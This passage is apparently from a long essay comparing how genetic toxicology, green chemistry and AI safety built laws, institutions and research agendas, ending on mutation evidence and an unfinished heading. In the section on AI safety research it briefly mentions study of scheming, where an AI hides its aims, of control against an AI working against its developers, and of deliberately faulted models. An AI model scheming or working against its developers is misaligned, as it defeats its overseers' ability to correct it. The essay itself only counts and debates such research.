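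Ten years on, parts of this settlement are again in doubt. Early in 2026 the House and the Senate held hearings on drafts to amend the Act and renew the EPA's power to charge fees, but Congress put the amendments off as the midterm elections approached. A stopgap spending law signed in September extended the fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). In August more than thirty scientists, health professionals and advocates had urged the Senate not to weaken the Act (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). Democrats then won both houses in the midterms. According to Aidala's *After the Midterms* (2026), the result does not itself amend any environmental regulation, but it changes who will set the agenda for hearings from January.

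A law can therefore give a field work for fifty years, and the field may still have to defend that work. The budget of the agency that reads the test results matters almost as much as the legal requirement to produce them.

### How a test result led to a ban

In 1977, when TSCA was still new, the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned children's sleepwear containing the flame retardant Tris, based on bacterial and early animal results. Manufacturers had begun adding Tris to meet federal flammability rules issued in 1973. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had petitioned the commission, called mutagenicity a "highly reliable predictor" of cancer, but later validation studies did not support so strong a claim.

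The commission already had power over a product that parents could recognise, so it did not have to wait for a general system of chemical testing. The scientists supplied a result and a campaign group turned it into a formal request, so the EMS did not have to campaign. A young field can prove its usefulness faster this way than by waiting for a comprehensive law.

But the ban covered only one chemical, and nobody had to show that a replacement, such as chlorinated Tris, was safer before selling it.

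### Green chemistry by invitation

In 1991 the EPA began offering grants for research into cleaner ways of making chemicals, and the presidential awards followed in 1995. From the start, the agency chose to work through education, information and voluntary partnerships. In 2004 Richard Engler, who led its work on green chemistry, said the programme had argued against becoming regulatory for almost its whole history. He thought the advantages were fairly self-evident and the real difficulty was getting people to realise they had the option. Anastas has said he supports a regulatory minimum but has never seen a regulation that really catalysed innovation.

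A good argument for offering prizes is that an official can require a company to run an existing test, but cannot require a chemist to discover a harmless solvent. Chemists also knew which processes were wasteful and which alternatives might work, and were more likely to share this with an agency offering a prize than with one that might impose a fine.

Voluntary programmes are also easy to neglect. At one time the EPA's green chemistry programme had a staff of one or two people, and its software for helping designers took years to build. Awards tend to go to companies that were already willing to change, and a company with a profitable but hazardous product can choose not to apply. Research has found that few chemical companies took up green chemistry, although studies differ on how much this was due to missing regulation and how much to technical difficulty and cost.

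Federal legislation stayed within the same limits. A bill to fund green chemistry research came before Congress repeatedly from 2004. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, supported it, but it never became law. In January 2021 Congress passed a law on "sustainable chemistry" that directed federal agencies to coordinate their research and support for the field but did not require any company to change a process.

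Support of this kind lasts only as long as officials want it to. In July 2025, six months after a change of administration, the EPA announced it would close its Office of Research and Development, which Anastas had once led. The decision was not aimed at green chemistry in particular, but it shows how little protection a research programme has when no regulatory decision depends on its results.

### California tries to go further

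Several states wanted more than this. Maxim lists a green chemistry programme in Michigan in 2006 and later rules on chemical risk in Washington, Maine, Minnesota, Oregon and Vermont. California made the most ambitious attempt. Its legislature commissioned a study from the University of California, Berkeley, which reported in 2006 that existing law left three gaps: companies did not have to produce enough information about toxicity, the government lacked the means to act on known hazards, and too little money went into safer alternatives. The lead author, Michael Wilson, argued that voluntary action would not close these gaps.

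Some of the movement's leaders were unhappy. Anastas, by then at the Green Chemistry Institute, told Wilson that the report should not have used the phrase "green chemistry", and complained that he was spending his time on calls from companies afraid of regulation. His worry was understandable, because the movement depended on companies' cooperation. But that dependence also meant that people who wanted binding rules could look like a threat to green chemistry.

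California passed two laws in 2008. One required the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control to identify chemicals of concern in consumer products and make companies examine alternatives. The other set up a public source of information on toxicity. The legislature dropped a requirement for manufacturers to disclose all their ingredients after Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger threatened a veto.

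The department invited the public to submit suggestions on a website, and collected 818 policy ideas from just over a hundred contributors. Most of the comments came from technical experts in companies, consultancies and universities. Consumers and community groups hardly took part, and the department had done little to prepare or publicise the exercise.

The hard bargaining happened when officials wrote the detailed rules. The department's first outline relied on manufacturers to decide how to redesign their products, on the grounds that manufacturers knew the products best. In November 2010, the department issued a version that discarded much of the earlier public input and favoured industry. Environmental groups threatened to sue, and the department withdrew the rule and left the problem to the next governor.

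California's rules finally took effect in 2013. The first products the state regulated under them, in 2017, were children's foam sleeping mats and similar items containing either of two flame retardants. One of these was chlorinated Tris, which had replaced the banned version of Tris forty years earlier. The California programme considers whether a better alternative exists, which the federal ban on Tris did not, but it works slowly and listed fewer than ten kinds of product in its first ten years. A mandate that requires a long investigation of each product creates some demand for green chemists, but far less than the demand for toxicologists created by a standard test for every new drug.

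### Laws and voluntary testing for AI

Governments deal with AI safety in both ways, though the comparison with chemicals is an inference. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the closest equivalent to a standing legal demand. Since August 2025, developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

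Developers must use standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but AI evaluators had no well-validated ones when the duty began. The EPA faced a milder version of this problem in 1976 and had protocols two years later. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally calls for outside evaluators as well as the developer's own staff but allows exceptions. Even dates fixed in law can slip, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

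California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, describe their assessments of new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators but do not have to use any. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have required yearly independent audits. New York passed a similar law to California's in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws are vulnerable to federal action, and President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

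These state laws mainly create demand for documents, which let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. But a developer can meet the requirement with its own staff and choice of tests, much as a chemical company could satisfy the original TSCA by submitting whatever data it already had.

Voluntary testing began around the time of the 2023 summit in Britain, when the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and the two institutes jointly tested a version of Claude that autumn. The institutes' staff can examine models that no university could obtain and use secret information about weapons that a private evaluator would not have. But the agreements gave neither institute the power to stop a release.

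These arrangements changed quickly in 2025. In January Trump revoked the 2023 White House order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. In June the American government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to put more weight on national security and American competitiveness. The British institute had become the AI Security Institute in February, without a change of government. Both institutes kept testing models, but the hazards they were supposed to look for had changed, and no law required anyone to keep looking for the old ones.

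The dispute over a federal law is about how much of this to make compulsory. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

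The history of chemical regulation partly supports the critics. Under the original TSCA, the EPA had to prove its case before it could restrict a chemical, and it failed even with asbestos. Proving that a catastrophe is imminent would be harder, because evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability but rarely when someone will use it. Unlicensed evaluators are also a concern, since commercial toxicology laboratories were accused of fraud in the 1970s.

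Limits like these also have arguments in their favor. A court hearing would make it harder for a president to block a model for political reasons. A licensing scheme written now might freeze immature tests or leave the work to a few established firms. Both arguments would be more convincing if the draft had not come from Anthropic, which would have to obey the law it was proposing. Epstein, by contrast, worked for a children's cancer research foundation when he helped to draft TSCA.

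The arrangements differ in how they create demand for safety knowledge, who supplies it and who pays.

| Arrangement | Source of demand | Who supplies the knowledge | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and pesticide approval | No sale without test results | Companies and contract laboratories | Companies |
| TSCA since 2016 | A decision on each new chemical; tests if ordered | Companies, laboratories and EPA reviewers | Companies and taxpayers |
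| Federal green chemistry programmes | Grants, awards and companies' own interest | University and company chemists | Taxpayers and companies |
| EU AI Act | A duty to evaluate the most capable models | Developers, with some outside evaluators | Developers |
| California's AI law | A duty to publish plans and report incidents | Developers | Developers |
| Government AI institutes | Agreements with developers | Government staff | Taxpayers |

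Drug and pesticide approval creates the steadiest demand for testing because companies can't sell a product without the required results. The EU AI Act could create nearly as steady a demand for AI evaluations if the Commission rejects poor ones. If it accepts whatever developers send, they will have little reason to pay for better evaluations.

### Choosing between a mandate and an invitation

A testing mandate keeps careless companies from undercutting careful ones and gives young scientists some confidence that jobs will exist. It makes most sense when a test is cheap, its errors are known and enough people can run it. The mutagenicity tests of 1976 met the first condition better than the other two, and the EPA and the National Toxicology Program spent the next ten years assessing how reliable they were.

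When this strategy fails, it is usually because compliance becomes routine. Laboratories run the required tests because the rules list them, officials file the results, and better tests aren't adopted until somebody changes the list. Leaders of the international commission that the mutagen societies set up in the 1970s worried that new rules would produce masses of expensive data that everyone would then forget. A market created by regulation can also weaken a movement's sense of purpose, and activism among the geneticists did decline after 1976.

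Voluntary work is useful for finding out what the law should require. Geneticists were teaching drug companies to test for mutations in 1970, six years before the Toxic Substances Control Act. By the time it passed, some firms had experience with the tests, and few could call a testing requirement impossible. The AI institutes can help in the same way if they publish which evaluations gave useful results and how much access those evaluations needed. A voluntary agreement is less useful if a company can cite it as a reason to have no law.

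Timing affects who writes the standards. Radiologists founded an international commission on radiation protection in 1928, when few governments had rules on the subject, and many governments later adopted its limits. The mutagen societies modelled a commission on it, but this one first met in 1977, after governments and international bodies had started to regulate chemicals. It competed with several other expert groups, never had the authority to settle which tests were valid, and closed in the mid-1990s for lack of money. AI evaluators are in a better position for now, because laws already call for standard methods that nobody has fully worked out.

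Anyone who proposes a law should also say who chooses the evaluator. If developers hire and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to please them. A regulator could instead collect fees from developers and choose the evaluators itself. The EPA's fees show that the government can make companies share the cost of oversight, but also that the funding needs a more permanent basis than a stopgap spending law.

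A mandate is probably failing if companies pass the required tests every year and no official can name a decision that a result changed. Another bad sign is an agency having to prove harm before it may ask for evidence of harm. A voluntary programme is mostly measuring goodwill if the same few willing companies take part each year, the others stay away, and a company that withdraws loses nothing. A field-builder can check how secure the field is by asking what would still be compulsory if the next government appointed a hostile director and cut the agency's staff to two.

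## Finding a lasting institutional home

A testing law creates work for a field, but somebody still has to employ the people who do it and train their successors. Universities do both in most sciences. Many genetic toxicologists instead worked for the federal government, and green chemists placed their institute inside the main professional society for American chemists. AI safety researchers set up their own organisations or took jobs at the companies whose products they worried about.

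### A science without departments

When Frickel published his book in 2004, thirty-five years after the EMS was founded, no American university or medical school had a regular department of genetic toxicology. The field's core was in federal laboratories, at Oak Ridge in the 1960s and later also at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), the National Cancer Institute, the FDA and the EPA.

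The founders therefore had to train people quickly and without academic departments. Around 1970, doctoral students in genetics almost never studied toxicology, and they learned the latest mutagen tests only if they worked with someone developing them. A new degree would have taken years to produce graduates, so the EMS taught scientists who already had jobs.

In July 1971 the society held a three-day workshop at Brown University for geneticists, toxicologists and medical researchers. The workshop's co-sponsors included the FDA, NIEHS and a drug manufacturers' foundation. Two of the four panels covered host-mediated tests, in which a researcher puts microbes or mammalian cells into a live animal, gives the animal a chemical and checks the cells for mutations. A third covered the dominant lethal test, in which a researcher gives male mice a chemical, mates them with untreated females and counts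 the embryos that die. The fourth covered broken chromosomes.

Three days was long enough to show scientists what the tests did, but too short to make them good at running them. In 1972 Marvin Legator drafted a plan for a month-long course, with lectures in the morning, laboratory work in the afternoon, and sessions on slide reading and statistics in the evening. Nobody funded it, so the society and its international federation settled for week-long courses, which they held fairly regularly in Italy, Canada, Britain, India and the United States.

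Research training took longer, and most of it happened in postdoctoral posts at the federal laboratories. In 1975 NIEHS reported that a "great shortage of scientists" had led its staff to start training people before and after their doctorates. Trainees who stayed in the field usually stayed in the federal system. This kept the laboratories staffed but probably left universities with fewer specialists to supervise the next generation. A graduate school of biomedical sciences, which Hollaender had helped to set up at Oak Ridge with the University of Tennessee in 1965, was a partial remedy.

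Scientists who could not attend a course could learn from books. Between 1971 and 1986, the EMS sponsored a ten-volume series called *Chemical Mutagens*, whose 111 articles described about half of the roughly 200 tests developed in those years. The journal *Mutation Research*, founded in 1964, added a section on environmental mutagens in 1973, one for reviews in 1975 and one for test results in 1976. The test results section printed negative results, which scientists often left unpublished, as well as positive ones. The society later started its own journal, *Environmental and Molecular Mutagenesis*.

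Universities eventually took up genetic toxicology without creating departments for it. By 2004 it was a standard part of American programmes in public health and environmental science, and biologists in other departments trained students in its methods. A field can survive this way for a long time, but it is less secure because a dean can drop a course much more easily than close a department.

Federal laboratories gave the field equipment that few universities could afford, but their priorities changed. In 1965 the mouse house at Oak Ridge held about 250,000 animals. When Frickel visited in 1997, it had lost much of its funding and many of its mice. In 2000 NIEHS opened a centre for toxicogenomics, the study of how chemicals affect the activity of many genes at once, and genetic toxicologists gained a well-funded place in the new science of genomes. Researchers whose interests did not fit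 current priorities had to improvise. One admitted to Frickel that he had paid for environmental research "under the table" from grants for mainstream work on mutation.

Legator's career suggests another limit of government work. He left the FDA in the early 1970s and, after a short time at Brown, helped establish a toxicology programme at the University of Texas medical school in Galveston. There he surveyed the health of people living beside petrochemical plants and gave expert evidence in lawsuits against polluters, work he could hardly have done as an FDA scientist.

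### The mutagen society after fifty-seven years

Frickel reports that membership of the EMS stayed at around 1,000 for most of the two decades before 2004. The society is now called the Environmental Mutagenesis and Genomics Society (EMGS). EMGS's *Our Leadership* lists two paid staff, an executive director and an assistant, and a group of members who still work on germ cells and inherited effects. According to IAEMGS's *Upcoming Meetings*, EMGS scheduled its 57th annual meeting online for October 2026. The online format could be a sign of tight finances, but many members may not have wanted to travel twice, since the field's international conference was due to take place in Edinburgh a month earlier.

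In June 2026 the society became an affiliate member of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology. In the announcement, the society's president, Karen Vasquez, called the move an important step in strengthening the society's role in advocacy and public policy (FASEB 2026). With two staff, the society can do little lobbying alone, but membership lets it take part in policy work without running its own campaign.

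The international federation of mutagen societies was in a weaker position when it met in South Korea in 2017. *The general Assembly of the International Association of Environmental Mutagenesis and Genomics* (Nohmi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the federation had 13 member societies, about 4,000 members and less than $5,000, not counting a loan to the conference's hosts. Its dues had not changed since 1973. A society paid 50 cents for each of its first 200 members, 75 cents for each of the next 200 and a dollar for each additional member. The European society had paid for 985 members in 2013 but for only 405 a year from 2014.

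Someone at the meeting asked whether the European society had really shrunk that much. The doubt was reasonable, because the federation calculated membership from the dues it received. Cao (2022), in *The establishment, development and future of the Chinese environmental mutagen society*, gives the Chinese society alone more than 5,000 members, more than the federation had counted worldwide. The federation's accounts are therefore weak evidence that scientists were leaving the field, though they are good evidence that national societies were unwilling to pay much for an international body.

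### Green chemistry joins the chemists' society

The Green Chemistry Institute began in 1997 as an independent non-profit and had temporary homes at the EPA and at Los Alamos, a government laboratory in New Mexico. It then moved into the American Chemical Society. Roberts dates the move to 2004, but a history of the institute published by the EPA gives January 2001. The earlier date is more likely, because the EPA worked closely with the institute. Roberts may have been thinking of when Paul Anastas arrived as the institute's first full-time director.

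The institute gained permanence as well as money and contacts. It added more than twenty chapters abroad. Its thirtieth annual conference is scheduled for June 2026, according to the American Chemical Society's *Green Chemistry & Sustainability*. The institute now leads the society's work on sustainable chemistry in general.

In 2005 the institute also formed a group with drug companies. The group has paid for academic research since 2007, according to the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *History*. The companies published a list of research priorities and compared their factories by process mass intensity, the total mass of materials needed to make a kilogram of product. A process that needs 26 kilograms of material for each kilogram of drug has a process mass intensity of 26 and an E-factor of 25, because the E-factor leaves out the product itself. Process mass intensity is the group's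 main measure and, like the E-factor, it encourages companies to cut waste but not necessarily hazard.

Roberts worried about how the move would affect green chemistry. Green chemists wanted to change what counts as essential chemical knowledge, for example by including toxicology, but they would now have to work within a society whose divisions reflected the traditional view. Roberts thought this effectively silenced some of the more radical voices. The society's leaders also praised green chemistry but committed little money to it, so it relied on industry. The movement's central message had shifted from preventing pollution to the profits companies could make by doing so, and academic chemists could conclude that it had little to do with them.

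Roberts wrote this in 2005, too early to know how far the effects would go. In 2006, Anastas objected to the California report that called for binding rules, which is consistent with the worry. But the EPA's programme had also preferred persuasion, so Anastas might have objected wherever the institute was based.

Green chemists also established themselves in publishing and teaching. Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry launched the journal *Green Chemistry* in 1999, and the American Chemical Society started one on sustainable chemistry and engineering in 2013. The University of Massachusetts Boston, where John Warner taught, created a doctorate in the subject, and the University of York offered a master's degree. Specialised degrees fit a little awkwardly with the founders' hope that every chemist would learn to work this way, but they produce teachers, who are needed to train other chemists.

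### Where AI safety researchers work

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research at 67 organisations and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work at 49. These figures come from listing known organisations and estimating each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work. They are probably too low. The estimate for Google DeepMind is about 30 people, for example, but its safety team may have had more than 40. The figures also exclude researchers who spend only part of their time on safety.

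A similar estimate for 2022 came to 400 people. Some of the increase comes from a longer list of organisations, and nobody knows the true rate of growth. The usual estimate for technical researchers, 21% a year, assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. It therefore overstates the early field's size and understates its growth.

AI safety has, however, taken up a growing share of papers at the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These conferences accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026, of which a language model classed 2,328 as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. The boundary between safety and subjects such as fairness is blurred, but this is unlikely to account for a rise of that size.

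Researchers from Google DeepMind helped write 107 of these safety papers, those from OpenAI 74 and those from Anthropic 51. MATS, a programme that pairs people early in their careers with mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, a research institute in Montreal with close ties to universities, led 46.

Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of these, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did, about 16%. The search missed perhaps one in ten such links, too few to change the pattern. Most of the other papers probably came from ordinary university groups, which would mean that full-time safety staff are concentrated in companies and non-profits while academics write much of the published research. Governments also employ safety researchers, mainly at the institutes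 that test models for regulators and other officials. The British institute has reported more than 100 technical staff.

### Whether the field became too insular

The AI safety community built its own institutions partly because universities were not interested. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe". Universities also lacked computing power, since by 2025 training a frontier model took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Researchers who expected human-level AI within a few years did not want to wait for journals to publish their work. They got funding from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and published on forums such as LessWrong.

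Transformer argues that this saved time but reduced scrutiny of the field and public trust in it. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal parts do, keep rediscovering known methods. Other critics compare research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, which read too much into the animals' behaviour. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual conferences. Some were too busy or did not know how to write conference papers. Others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, which is more worrying because it leaves out critics they had never heard of.

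Coefficient Giving gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and the time of Transformer's article. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the people around it more believable. However, the article rests mostly on interviews and examples.

Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton University had studied the same community from 2022. To understand the field's "epistemic culture", a sociologist's term for how a group produces and spreads knowledge, they read its founding texts and traced which research, fellowships and new institutions its donors were funding. They found that a growing number of newcomers had no connection with effective altruism, but still had to pass through institutions that its supporters had shaped. Some prize competitions, with prize pools of up to $1 million, had moved into academic conferences.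 Ahmed asked the community to be more open to outside criticism.

Tracing funding is a good way to find out what donors built, but it can make a field look more unified than it is because it leaves out people who never applied to those donors.

Defenders of the separate institutions mostly point to their speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overloaded reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. On the forums, anyone can read the work for free, and authors get detailed comments within days. These are real advantages, but quick comments from people who share an author's assumptions are a poor substitute for slower review by people who don't. The case for speed also assumes that dangerous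 AI will arrive soon. If it arrives later than the researchers expect, they will have given up years of scrutiny to publish a few months earlier.

Another reply is that the problem would solve itself. A reader of Ahmed's article, commenting as SusanC, predicted in 2023 that newcomers from fields such as computer security would soon outnumber the community's established members. The conference figures suggest that she was largely right. But some of the community's own topics still rarely appear at the conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers, only nine were about control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were working against its developers. Five were about models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault. More of this research appears in workshops, online reports and forum posts, so the isolation that Transformer describes may now apply more to particular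 topics than to the whole field.

### Choosing a home

The possible homes differ in what they offer. The ratings in this table are a judgement based on the three histories.

| Home | Stability of money | Freedom to criticise | Supply of trained people | Access to what must be studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Good for years at a time, then subject to new budgets and priorities | Good towards companies, poor towards the government | Postdoctoral posts, but needs universities for degrees | Easy for chemicals; by agreement for unreleased AI models |
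| Professional society of the parent discipline | Secure but modest | Limited by members and sponsors | Courses and conferences, no degrees | Through members' contacts |
| University | Permanent posts, short grants | Best, especially with tenure | Best, but slow | Easy for chemicals; mostly public models for AI |
| Company | Generous while it suits the business | Poor towards the employer | Hires people trained elsewhere | Best |
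| Donor-funded institute | Depends on a few donors | Good towards companies, weaker towards donors | Quick fellowships | By permission |

Access to models affects the choice of where to work most, because AI safety researchers who need to examine an unreleased model must work for its developer or get the developer's consent. Much other safety research needs only models that anyone can download, and researchers who do it give up some freedom for little gain if they join a frontier lab. Krueger thinks many researchers believe they must be in industry to work on the best models, but some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

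Starting a field in a company or donor-funded institute is sensible when universities are hostile and the work is urgent, but staying there is risky. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 120 of the safety papers from the three conferences, and the next-largest philanthropic funder in ten. If that one donor changed its priorities, many non-profits would be in trouble at the same time. University posts are the obvious safeguard, and they are easier to get now that AI safety is popular with students. Someone with a large grant could endow a few professorships before adding another fellowship programme, or follow Oak Ridge and let students earn a degree while working at a better-equipped institute.

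A professional society suits a movement that wants to change everyone's habits, as green chemists did, because it reaches teachers and employers across the discipline, but it suits critics less well. Before joining a society, the movement's leaders could ask for the right to publish without approval and for a budget that sponsors do not control, since they will have less bargaining power afterward.

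Scientists often notice that their institution is constraining their work when they start planning around it, for example by hiding a project inside an unrelated grant or dropping an idea because their employer would never let them publish it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that colleagues chose projects with the company's review in mind, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right.

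Outsiders can see other signs, such as research clustering around whatever the main funder likes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Interpretability of all kinds is the largest category among the conference papers, with 657 of the 2,328. But it also suits universities, because researchers can do much of it on small models, so its popularity alone does not prove his point. His case would be stronger if researchers kept working on the topic after its results disappointed them and said in private that they could not get money for anything else.

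It is a warning sign when researchers never criticize the organization that hosts or funds them, in a donor-funded institute as much as in a company. If an institute has never questioned a project its donor supports, its staff have most likely learned to avoid such criticism.

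## Keeping the original purpose after success

A field can have secure jobs, a legal mandate and its own journals while few of its members still work on the harm it was founded to prevent. The founders of genetic toxicology feared that chemicals were damaging human heredity, but cancer became the field's main concern. The founders of green chemistry wanted chemists to design less toxic molecules, but most green chemists came to work on other things. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change is neglect or good judgement, because researchers should change course if they learn that the original harm is small.

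### Crow's four recommendations

Frickel judges the geneticists' movement by the four things that Crow's 1968 article asked for.

| Recommendation | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A registry of data on mutagens | Oak Ridge began building its database in 1970 | Met |
| A programme to screen chemicals | The 1976 Act, and approval rules for drugs and pesticides | Met for drugs and pesticides, partly met for other chemicals |
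| Better and cheaper tests | About 200 tests between 1971 and 1986 | Met |
| Genetic monitoring of human populations | A few scattered studies | Not met |

Frickel counts the screening programme as a success because the 1976 Act put testing into law. This is generous, since the EPA could rarely require a test.

Crow had admitted that monitoring people would be "both difficult and expensive". New mutations are rare, so scientists would have had to examine a great many families and then separate the effects of chemicals from those of age, smoking and radiation. When Frickel wrote in 2004, scientists were using only one test on mammalian germ cells to monitor populations. He also cites a 2001 review of studies of chromosome damage in exposed people, very few of which had measured the kind of damage that would reveal the effects of long-term exposure.

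The lack of monitoring matters more than a score of three out of four suggests. The registry, the screening and the tests produced information about chemicals, but only monitoring could have shown whether people were inheriting more mutations than before. Without it, the movement's scientists never found out whether they had protected anyone's descendants.

### From inherited damage to cancer

Frickel describes several related shifts in the field. Scientists paid less attention to germ cells and future generations, and more to somatic cells and living people. They had once worried about harmful mutations accumulating in whole populations, but by 2004 they talked more about gene therapy for individual patients. They became more concerned with prescribed drugs than with pollution and pesticides. Until the end of the 1980s, the field mostly worked on identifying hazardous chemicals, and after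 that on the molecular mechanisms of mutation. Frickel acknowledges that these trends were not uniform.

Funding had pushed the field towards cancer research from the start. Muller told Lederberg in 1950 that his own work depended on cancer grants and that the funders were becoming less willing to pay for genetics. When Ames claimed in 1973 that carcinogens are mutagens, he gave regulators a strong reason to want mutation tests, which they used mainly to screen chemicals for carcinogens.

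Success also removed the reason to organise. Once the law required testing and it had become routine, the founders had most of what they had campaigned for, and by the late 1970s the activism was fading.

Prestige probably played a part too. Several scientists told Frickel that identifying hazards had never been "real science". Others complained that the EMS was slow to take up molecular biology and that its leaders refused to drop "environmental" from its name. Frickel thinks these scientists were wrong to treat science and activism as opposed. He warns that explaining how a mutation happens does not protect anyone from the chemical that causes it, though he does not object to research on mechanisms.

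He gives less evidence for the drift than for the movement's rise. For the later decades he relies on interviews, a few reviews and some official documents, and he does not count papers or grants. He makes a convincing case for the direction of change, but its size is uncertain.

The opposing view is that scientists simply followed the evidence. By the mid-1970s they had good reason to think that many mutagens cause cancer, and they could count cancer deaths. Evidence of inherited damage was much harder to find. In 1981 Neel and his colleagues reported on the children of survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Every measure of genetic damage was slightly higher than normal, but none of the increases was statistically significant. If the bombs caused so little detectable damage in survivors' children, a geneticist could reasonably doubt that a food additive would cause more.

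The move towards mechanisms is also easy to defend. After the Ames test agreed with rodent studies less often than expected, scientists needed to know how a chemical caused tumours before they could interpret a result. Continuing to rank chemicals by their effects on bacteria despite this evidence would not have served the field's purpose.

However, evidence alone does not explain why the field turned to cancer. Scientists did so before the 1981 report, and decades before anyone could count the new mutations in a child's whole genome. They had not shown that human germ cells were safe from chemicals, and few of them had the means to find out.

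### What scientists have since learned about inherited damage

Researchers can now sequence the DNA of a child and both parents and count the child's mutations that neither parent carries. *Genetic and chemotherapeutic influences on germline hypermutation* (Kaplanis, Ide and colleagues, 2022) examined 21,879 British families in which a child had a rare genetic disease. The typical child had 62 new single-letter mutations. Each extra year of the father's age added about 1.3 mutations, and each extra year of the mother's age added about 0.35.

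Only 12 children had far more mutations than their parents' ages would predict, with between 110 and 425 each. In five of these families, the father's chemotherapy before conception was probably a key cause. Two of the five fathers had taken nitrogen mustards, which are related to the mustard gas that Auerbach and Robson studied in 1941. Their children shared a previously unknown pattern of mutations.

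Kaplanis and colleagues conclude that the germline, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, is well protected, and that most people with such high counts will not have a genetic disease. This is strong evidence against the "genetic emergency" that Crow feared. If a powerful mutagen had been in common use, a search of nearly 22,000 families with sick children should have found far more than 12 cases.

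It is much weaker evidence against Crow's other fear, that weak mutagens might slightly raise everyone's mutation rate. A search for unusual children cannot detect an effect that all children share. If a chemical raised the rate by 1%, the typical child would have about 0.6 more mutations, roughly as many as if the father were six months older. Even if chance were the only other source of variation, researchers would need about 2,500 exposed and 2,500 unexposed children to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the chemical had reached everybody, they would have no unexposed children for comparison.

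*A sibling study of variation in parental mutation rates* (2026) reports that parents' ages explain about 70% of the variation between people. Other causes have been hard to identify, partly because one child gives only a rough estimate of a parent's mutation rate.

Mutations can be measured more directly in sperm. *Chemotherapy and the somatic mutation burden of sperm* (Picciotto, Arenas-Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports on usable samples from 14 men who had been through chemotherapy. Six had more mutations than expected for their age. On average, the treated men's sperm had 28 more mutations than untreated men's, about as many as 22 years of aging would add at the rate Kaplanis and colleagues found. One man, who had received twelve drugs, had more than ten times the expected number.

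Picciotto and colleagues had no samples from before treatment, so some of the men might already have had high mutation rates. They therefore gave mice the drug cisplatin, and after three rounds of treatment the mutation rate in their sperm was about four times that of untreated mice. This makes the drugs the most likely explanation for the men's results, though 14 men are too few to show which drugs are responsible.

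More mutations do not necessarily mean more illness. *Cancer therapy and risk of congenital malformations in children* (2019) found that, among children whose fathers had testicular cancer, those conceived after chemotherapy had no more malformations than those conceived before it. Picciotto and colleagues reply that such studies usually lack records of which fathers used sperm stored before treatment, and do not check for many of the conditions that new mutations cause.

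The evidence on everyday chemicals still comes mostly from animals. *Paternal exposure to benzo(a)pyrene induces genome-wide mutations in mouse offspring* (2019) tested a substance found in tobacco smoke, and noted that scientists knew of many germ-cell mutagens in rodents but had accepted none in humans. *Coal Tar-Based Driveway Sealant Extract Induces Mutations* (2026) found strong effects in the liver and bone marrow of mice. Mutations in their germ cells tended to increase with the dose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Animal results therefore support both the geneticists' original worry and the view that germ cells are unusually well protected.

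Frickel was uneasy that concern had moved from pollutants to prescribed drugs, yet the best evidence of inherited mutations in people has come from drugs. This does not show that pollutants are safe, because an effect is easiest to find in cancer patients, who receive very large doses that their doctors record.

Interest in the original question is reviving. Frickel mentions geneticists at the EPA who had begun to take it up again by 2004. A newer method, duplex sequencing, reads both strands of each DNA molecule, which lets scientists tell real mutations from copying errors and count the mutations in sperm without waiting for children to be born. *Frequency and spectrum of mutations in human sperm measured using duplex sequencing* (2024) found that its results correlated with those from family studies. It also stated that ageing was the only thing yet convincingly shown to cause mutations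 in human germ cells. The later work on chemotherapy comes close to establishing another cause. Crow called for monitoring human populations more than fifty years ago. Scientists now have the means to do it, but they still need funding.

### Why Bruce Ames changed his mind

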